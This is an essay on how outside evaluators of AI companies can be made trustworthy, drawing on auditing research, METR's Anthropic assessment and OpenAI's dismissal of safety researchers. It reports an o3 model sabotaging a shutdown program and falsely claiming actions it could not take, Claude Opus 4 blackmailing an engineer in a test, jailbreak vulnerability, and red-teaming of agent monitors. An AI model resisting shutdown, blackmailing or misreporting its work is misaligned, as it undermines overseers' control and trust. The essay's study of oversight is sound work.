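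The argument fails if customers don't know whether a company has run the test, as Ronald Dye showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). Suppose there are also five untested companies whose products are just as safe on average. If the companies that scored 1 and 2 keep quiet, the seven silent companies average about 2.6, so the company that scored 2 is better off keeping quiet. The argument also fails if publishing has its own drawbacks, such as revealing trade secrets, because a company may then keep quiet for reasons other than a bad score.

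It also fails if customers don't treat silence as a bad sign. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). One player saw a number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or say nothing, and earned more if a second player guessed high. Players with low numbers often said nothing, and the guessers were not suspicious enough of their silence.

In May 2025 Anthropic published a 120-page account of its tests of Claude Opus 4, including a simulation in which the model blackmailed an engineer. Today Headline's *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* describes the backlash, in which some people said the results made them distrust both the model and the company. That spring Google had published the equivalent document for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model, and OpenAI had published none for GPT-4.1, which it said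 was not a frontier model. Specialists criticised both companies, but a missing document gives the press nothing as striking as blackmail to report. A company comparing these reactions might well have decided to publish less.

Readers who follow the subject closely may react differently. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator thezvi admitted that he had been wrong to doubt the value of the company's periodic risk reports. The August 2026 edition contained alarming information that Anthropic did not have to disclose, and it left him with a somewhat better opinion of the company, provided that Anthropic had not silently left out the worst. Disclosure alone can't show whether that condition is met. It also may not persuade many other people. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, said in Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass* in 2025 that he doubted the average American would trust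 AI companies more because a law made them disclose how they reduce biological risks, though he thought the bill might still be worth passing.

### Admitting a conflict of interest

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore found that disclosing an adviser's conflict of interest can lead people to worse judgments. They asked people who saw jars of coins only briefly and from a distance to estimate the coins' value. Each person had an adviser who could examine the jars more closely. Advisers paid for the accuracy of the other person's estimate suggested about $16.50 on average. Advisers who earned more when the estimate was high suggested about $20 if this incentive was secret, and about $24 if the other person knew of it. People who knew of the incentive discounted the advice by only about $2 more than people who didn't. This was too little to offset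 the $4 rise in the advice, so their estimates were worse.

The advisers may have exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected, or felt free to exaggerate once they had given fair warning. They were also strangers with no reputation to lose, unlike a company that needs to keep its customers. But the experiment is a good reason not to assume that disclosing a conflict of interest removes its effects. When Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate its models in September 2026, it announced that it would pay for the work itself and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing this, but Accenture still has an incentive to please the company paying it.

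### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes a two-year experiment that tested what happens when an auditor no longer has to please the company it audits. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran it with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The state required certain factories to have a yearly pollution audit, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The researchers randomly placed about half of 473 such factories under new rules.

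The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers then revisited some of the factories and measured the same pollutants. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

Auditors under the old system reported many pollution readings as just below the legal limit when the true figures were above it. Under the new rules, they were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring more honest people. The factories also cut their pollution by a modest average of about 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the worst polluters.

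Because the researchers changed payment, assignment and rechecking together, we can't tell from the experiment how much each contributed. It is also harder to recheck a judgement that an AI model is unlikely to escape human control than to remeasure smoke, where engineers can expect similar results each time. But some claims by AI companies, such as Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days before using a new model for capability research, are as easy to recheck as smoke measurements.

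### Seals of approval

The Gujarat experiment measured the audits' accuracy but not trust in the factories. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), by Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues, studied trust through 12 interviews and a survey of 302 people. Participants said a label would make them more willing to trust and use an AI system, especially when the stakes were high, as in medicine. The label eased worries about privacy more than worries about whether the system worked well.

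*In Seal We Trust?* (Magdalena Wischnewski and colleagues, 2024) found that certification seals generally made no difference to people's trust in an AI system, except among those who trusted the institution that issued the seal. Even good work by an examiner the public has never heard of may therefore do little for a company's reputation.

Seals can also raise trust in companies that don't deserve it. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011), Benjamin Edelman found that websites with a privacy seal from TRUSTe, the best-known certifier at the time, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. TRUSTe checked applicants so lightly that dubious sites could easily get a seal, and those sites had the most use for one. A lax evaluator of AI would likewise be most useful to the companies with the most to hide.

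### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, carried out a much more thorough check of Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff studied how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, which reproduces METR's text in German, Anthropic showed them figures on each stage of training and the computing power it used, test scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for future ones. They also interviewed employees.

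According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they estimated that the models' scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and believed that AI's help accounted for most of the acceleration. Outsiders could not have worked this out from released products. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that someone who saw only the public models could argue that progress had not sped up, apart from a jump when Mythos appeared, but the unreleased models make that argument untenable.

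METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed much of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that this had happened and describe in general terms what was missing. It warned that the hidden evidence was open to several interpretations and that the public would have to rely on METR's judgement far more than was ideal. METR had been in a better position that spring, when it reviewed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

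Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, so a reader can't tell whether the redacted material would help competitors or embarrass Anthropic.

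The assessment also tested a claim Anthropic had already published. In August the company reported that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). On 5 November METR published both a review of that claim and its own estimate that progress had become about twice as fast. The two estimates conflict less than they appear to, because Anthropic compared its research with what it would have been without AI, while METR compared recent progress with earlier progress and had two more months of data.

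Still, Ajeya Cotra of METR said publicly that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. Five days after METR's review, Anthropic acknowledged in an amended share filing that it had met the threshold, though it said it based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

An outside check had therefore challenged a company's account of itself, and the company had soon moved closer to the examiner's view. This was not a hard test of METR's independence, because a report that Anthropic was improving twice as fast would also have pleased investors in the month the company sold shares. METR's earlier criticisms had no such appeal to investors. In March, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents and found several new weaknesses. In May,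 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

One of METR's objections in May was that Anthropic had relied on a small, loosely worded survey of its staff. The autumn figures support that objection. Employees who used the most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, while the company's measured progress had only doubled. Some of that gap may be real, since faster employees still have to wait for computers to finish their experiments, but the gap makes staff opinion a poor guide to the pace of the whole company.

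### METR's ties to Anthropic

David Sacks and other critics doubt that METR is independent, because it has links to people who work for Anthropic or have invested in it. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, METR replies that neither AI companies nor the executives who run them give it money. METR's website adds that it can't accept donations made by frontier companies' employees or at their direction. It also discloses that the companies give it a significant amount of free use of their models.

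In September, the writer Kevin Bass made a more specific accusation in a post that drew nearly 5 million views. He claimed that Dustin Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help fund his foundation, Good Ventures, and another grant-maker, Coefficient Giving, which both support METR. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeated the claim without verifying it. Moskovitz replied that the shares were entirely in his foundation and brought him no personal benefit. Alexander Berger, the head of Coefficient Giving, wrote that the shares had not literally gone to his organisation.

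METR's list of supporters names neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving, but it ends with "many others", so either could still be a supporter. The list does show other links to Anthropic's investors. METR has received money from Schmidt Sciences and from people at the trading firm Jane Street. It has also received money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes Jaan Tallinn's money. Tallinn and Eric Schmidt invested in Anthropic in 2021, and Jane Street invested later. Sacks is therefore right that some of METR's supporters have had a stake in Anthropic, and METR's answer about companies and executives doesn't address this.

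These links don't show that any donor influenced METR's findings. METR raised about $71 million in commitments from a range of donors in the six months to August 2026. Several of the listed donors are known for worrying about AI, so they might be more disappointed by a lenient review than by a harsh one.

SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, makes a better argument, which doesn't depend on tracing money. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), he quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre where some of those employees also have desks. He notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw. He adds that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can take back any authority it gives METR.

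METR has more or less confirmed the last point in another case. METR and its partner Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices to examine the Hugging Face attack, then edited their report in response to OpenAI's comments. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that they changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone, though they said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also said some of their decisions reflected the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident. They were open about this, but examiners who worry about future invitations are not fully independent, whoever funds them.

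### Accenture and the terms of access

Anthropic confirmed its deal with Accenture on 18 September, six days after Amodei promised to admit outsiders. Faculty, an AI company that Accenture owns, will lead the work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). The work includes testing safeguards and red-teaming, or deliberately trying to make models misbehave. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Each may also work with others, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership*.

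Anthropic and Accenture were already business partners. In December 2025 Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group to sell Claude to large organisations, and said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Accenture has also become the largest user of Claude Code. If Faculty reported that Claude was dangerous, it would harm a product that its parent company sells. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter saying that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they examine, a standard Accenture plainly does not meet.

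Outside auditors can be harder to trust when they also sell other services to the company they audit. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding enormous debts, and in 2002 Congress barred auditors from selling many other services to the public companies they audit.

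The companies were slower to settle what evaluators could publish. Amodei had said in September that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon promised them editorial independence. Yet two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over publication because they feared trade secrets would reach rivals. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it was asking only to remove confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports.

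Anthropic published more generous terms in the same week as the Reuters report. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. SecureBio, a newer evaluator and a nonprofit that works on biological threats, needs approval to publish. Anthropic also reserves the right to approve reports from new partners while they learn how its models work, so Faculty, which it pays, starts with less freedom to criticise it than METR has.

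### Government institutes and uninvited outsiders

Government institutes don't depend on AI companies for their income. Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023, and the United States set up a similar body, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both relied on voluntary agreements with developers for early access to models, so they still needed the companies' goodwill. In May 2024 the British institute reported that every model whose safeguards it had tested was highly vulnerable to simple jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass those safeguards. But it identified the models by colours instead of names, so customers couldn't tell which companies had made them.

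Governments also have their own interests. In autumn 2025 the American centre reported that models from China's DeepSeek were less capable than leading American ones and much easier to hijack. The tests may have been sound, but the commerce secretary presented the results as proof of American superiority. The findings therefore warrant the same caution as a company's report on its competitor.

Outsiders with no contract can be blunter. In May 2025 the nonprofit Palisade Research, using only the access that any paying developer has, reported that OpenAI's o3 model had sabotaged a shutdown program in 7 of 100 runs, even though the researchers had told it to allow itself to be shut down. OpenAI let another nonprofit, Transluce, test o3 before release. In *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025), Transluce reported that the model often claimed to have done things it couldn't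 do, such as running code on a laptop, and defended these false claims when challenged. Transluce published this on the day OpenAI launched the model, so early access does not always prevent an examiner from publishing criticism.

| Examiner | Who pays | Who chooses the examiner | What the examiner sees | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Donors | Anthropic | Unreleased models, internal systems and staff | METR, apart from redactions |
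| Accenture's Faculty at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Less than METR at first | Anthropic may approve reports at first |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | Taxpayers | The government, with the company's agreement | Some models before release | The institute, within its agreements |
| Palisade and similar outsiders | Mostly donors | Nobody | Released models | The outsiders |

Outside groups like Palisade have the most freedom and the least access. They can show that a released model behaves badly, but they could not have discovered how quickly Anthropic's unreleased models were improving.

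### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Evaluators also need employees who will tell them where to look. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. According to his account, quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), the company told him he was dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

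Balesni said the company had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. In a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, the three fired researchers wrote that he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. They worried that their former colleagues would now be afraid to disagree openly about safety, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

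OpenAI said an investigation had found that all three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. According to its statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, the breach of trust went beyond what the letter described. The company said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and promised to go ahead with embedding outside assessors.

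Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled. thezvi observes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most outsiders who commented believed the researchers, but that probably reflects OpenAI's reputation more than evidence about this case. Some facts favour the company. Korbak had earlier written on social media that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy to be allowed to say so, which suggests the company had tolerated his criticism. Korbak had also feared that OpenAI might cut METR off, but it did not. On 22 October METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and had found new weaknesses, although they may have done much of that work before the dismissals.

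Other facts favour the researchers. If Korbak's account is accurate, OpenAI dismissed the person whose job was to speak to investigators and did not tell him which conversation had broken the rules. Wang wrote that the three were not the first to leave in suspicious circumstances. OpenAI had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 for an alleged leak. By his account, he had sent a planning document on safety to three outside researchers after checking it for sensitive material.

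Even if OpenAI was entirely justified, its other employees don't know what they may share with METR. With a strict rule, they would at least know which documents to withhold, but an unexplained dismissal gives them a reason to avoid METR altogether. California's SB 53 would be of limited help. It protects safety staff who tell the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a serious danger, but it doesn't cover reports to METR.

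### What would make an outside check worth trusting

The results from Gujarat suggest first changing how evaluators are paid. AI companies can pay for evaluations, but they should do so through a common fund that someone else spends, so that no evaluator loses income by writing a harsh report. Anthropic says it wants this in the long term. A common fund would also make evaluators less dependent on donors who own shares in the companies. A rule barring evaluators from other business with those companies would exclude Accenture in its present position.

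Whoever runs the fund should also appoint the evaluators, a choice Illinois's new audit law leaves to the developers. An evaluator that the company can't dismiss would have less reason to soften its report to be invited back. Gujarat could assign auditors at random because it had plenty of them, but very few people can evaluate a frontier model, and many of them know one another. A regulator would probably have to rotate a small number of teams and train more.

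METR's autumn assessment makes a strong case for access to unreleased models, internal data and staff, and METR has proposed letting evaluators interview employees in private. Someone else should also repeat part of the evaluators' work, as the engineers did in Gujarat. A second team could examine the evidence Anthropic removed from METR's report and say whether it reached the same conclusion. The public still wouldn't see any trade secrets, but it would no longer depend on one organisation's judgement.

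Anthropic's publication terms for METR are a reasonable start, because readers at least learn that something important is missing. But METR can only object to a redaction, and Anthropic has the final say. A court or regulator could read the disputed passage in private and decide whether it contains a real trade secret or just an embarrassing fact.

Employees need similar protection. A company that lets in outside evaluators could give its staff written rules about what they may share, and treat anything they tell an evaluator within those rules as part of their job. If it then dismissed someone over those conversations, it would have to state the reason in writing and show its evidence to an independent reviewer. Under this system, OpenAI could have shown that the three researchers leaked its secrets, if they did, without publishing the secrets.
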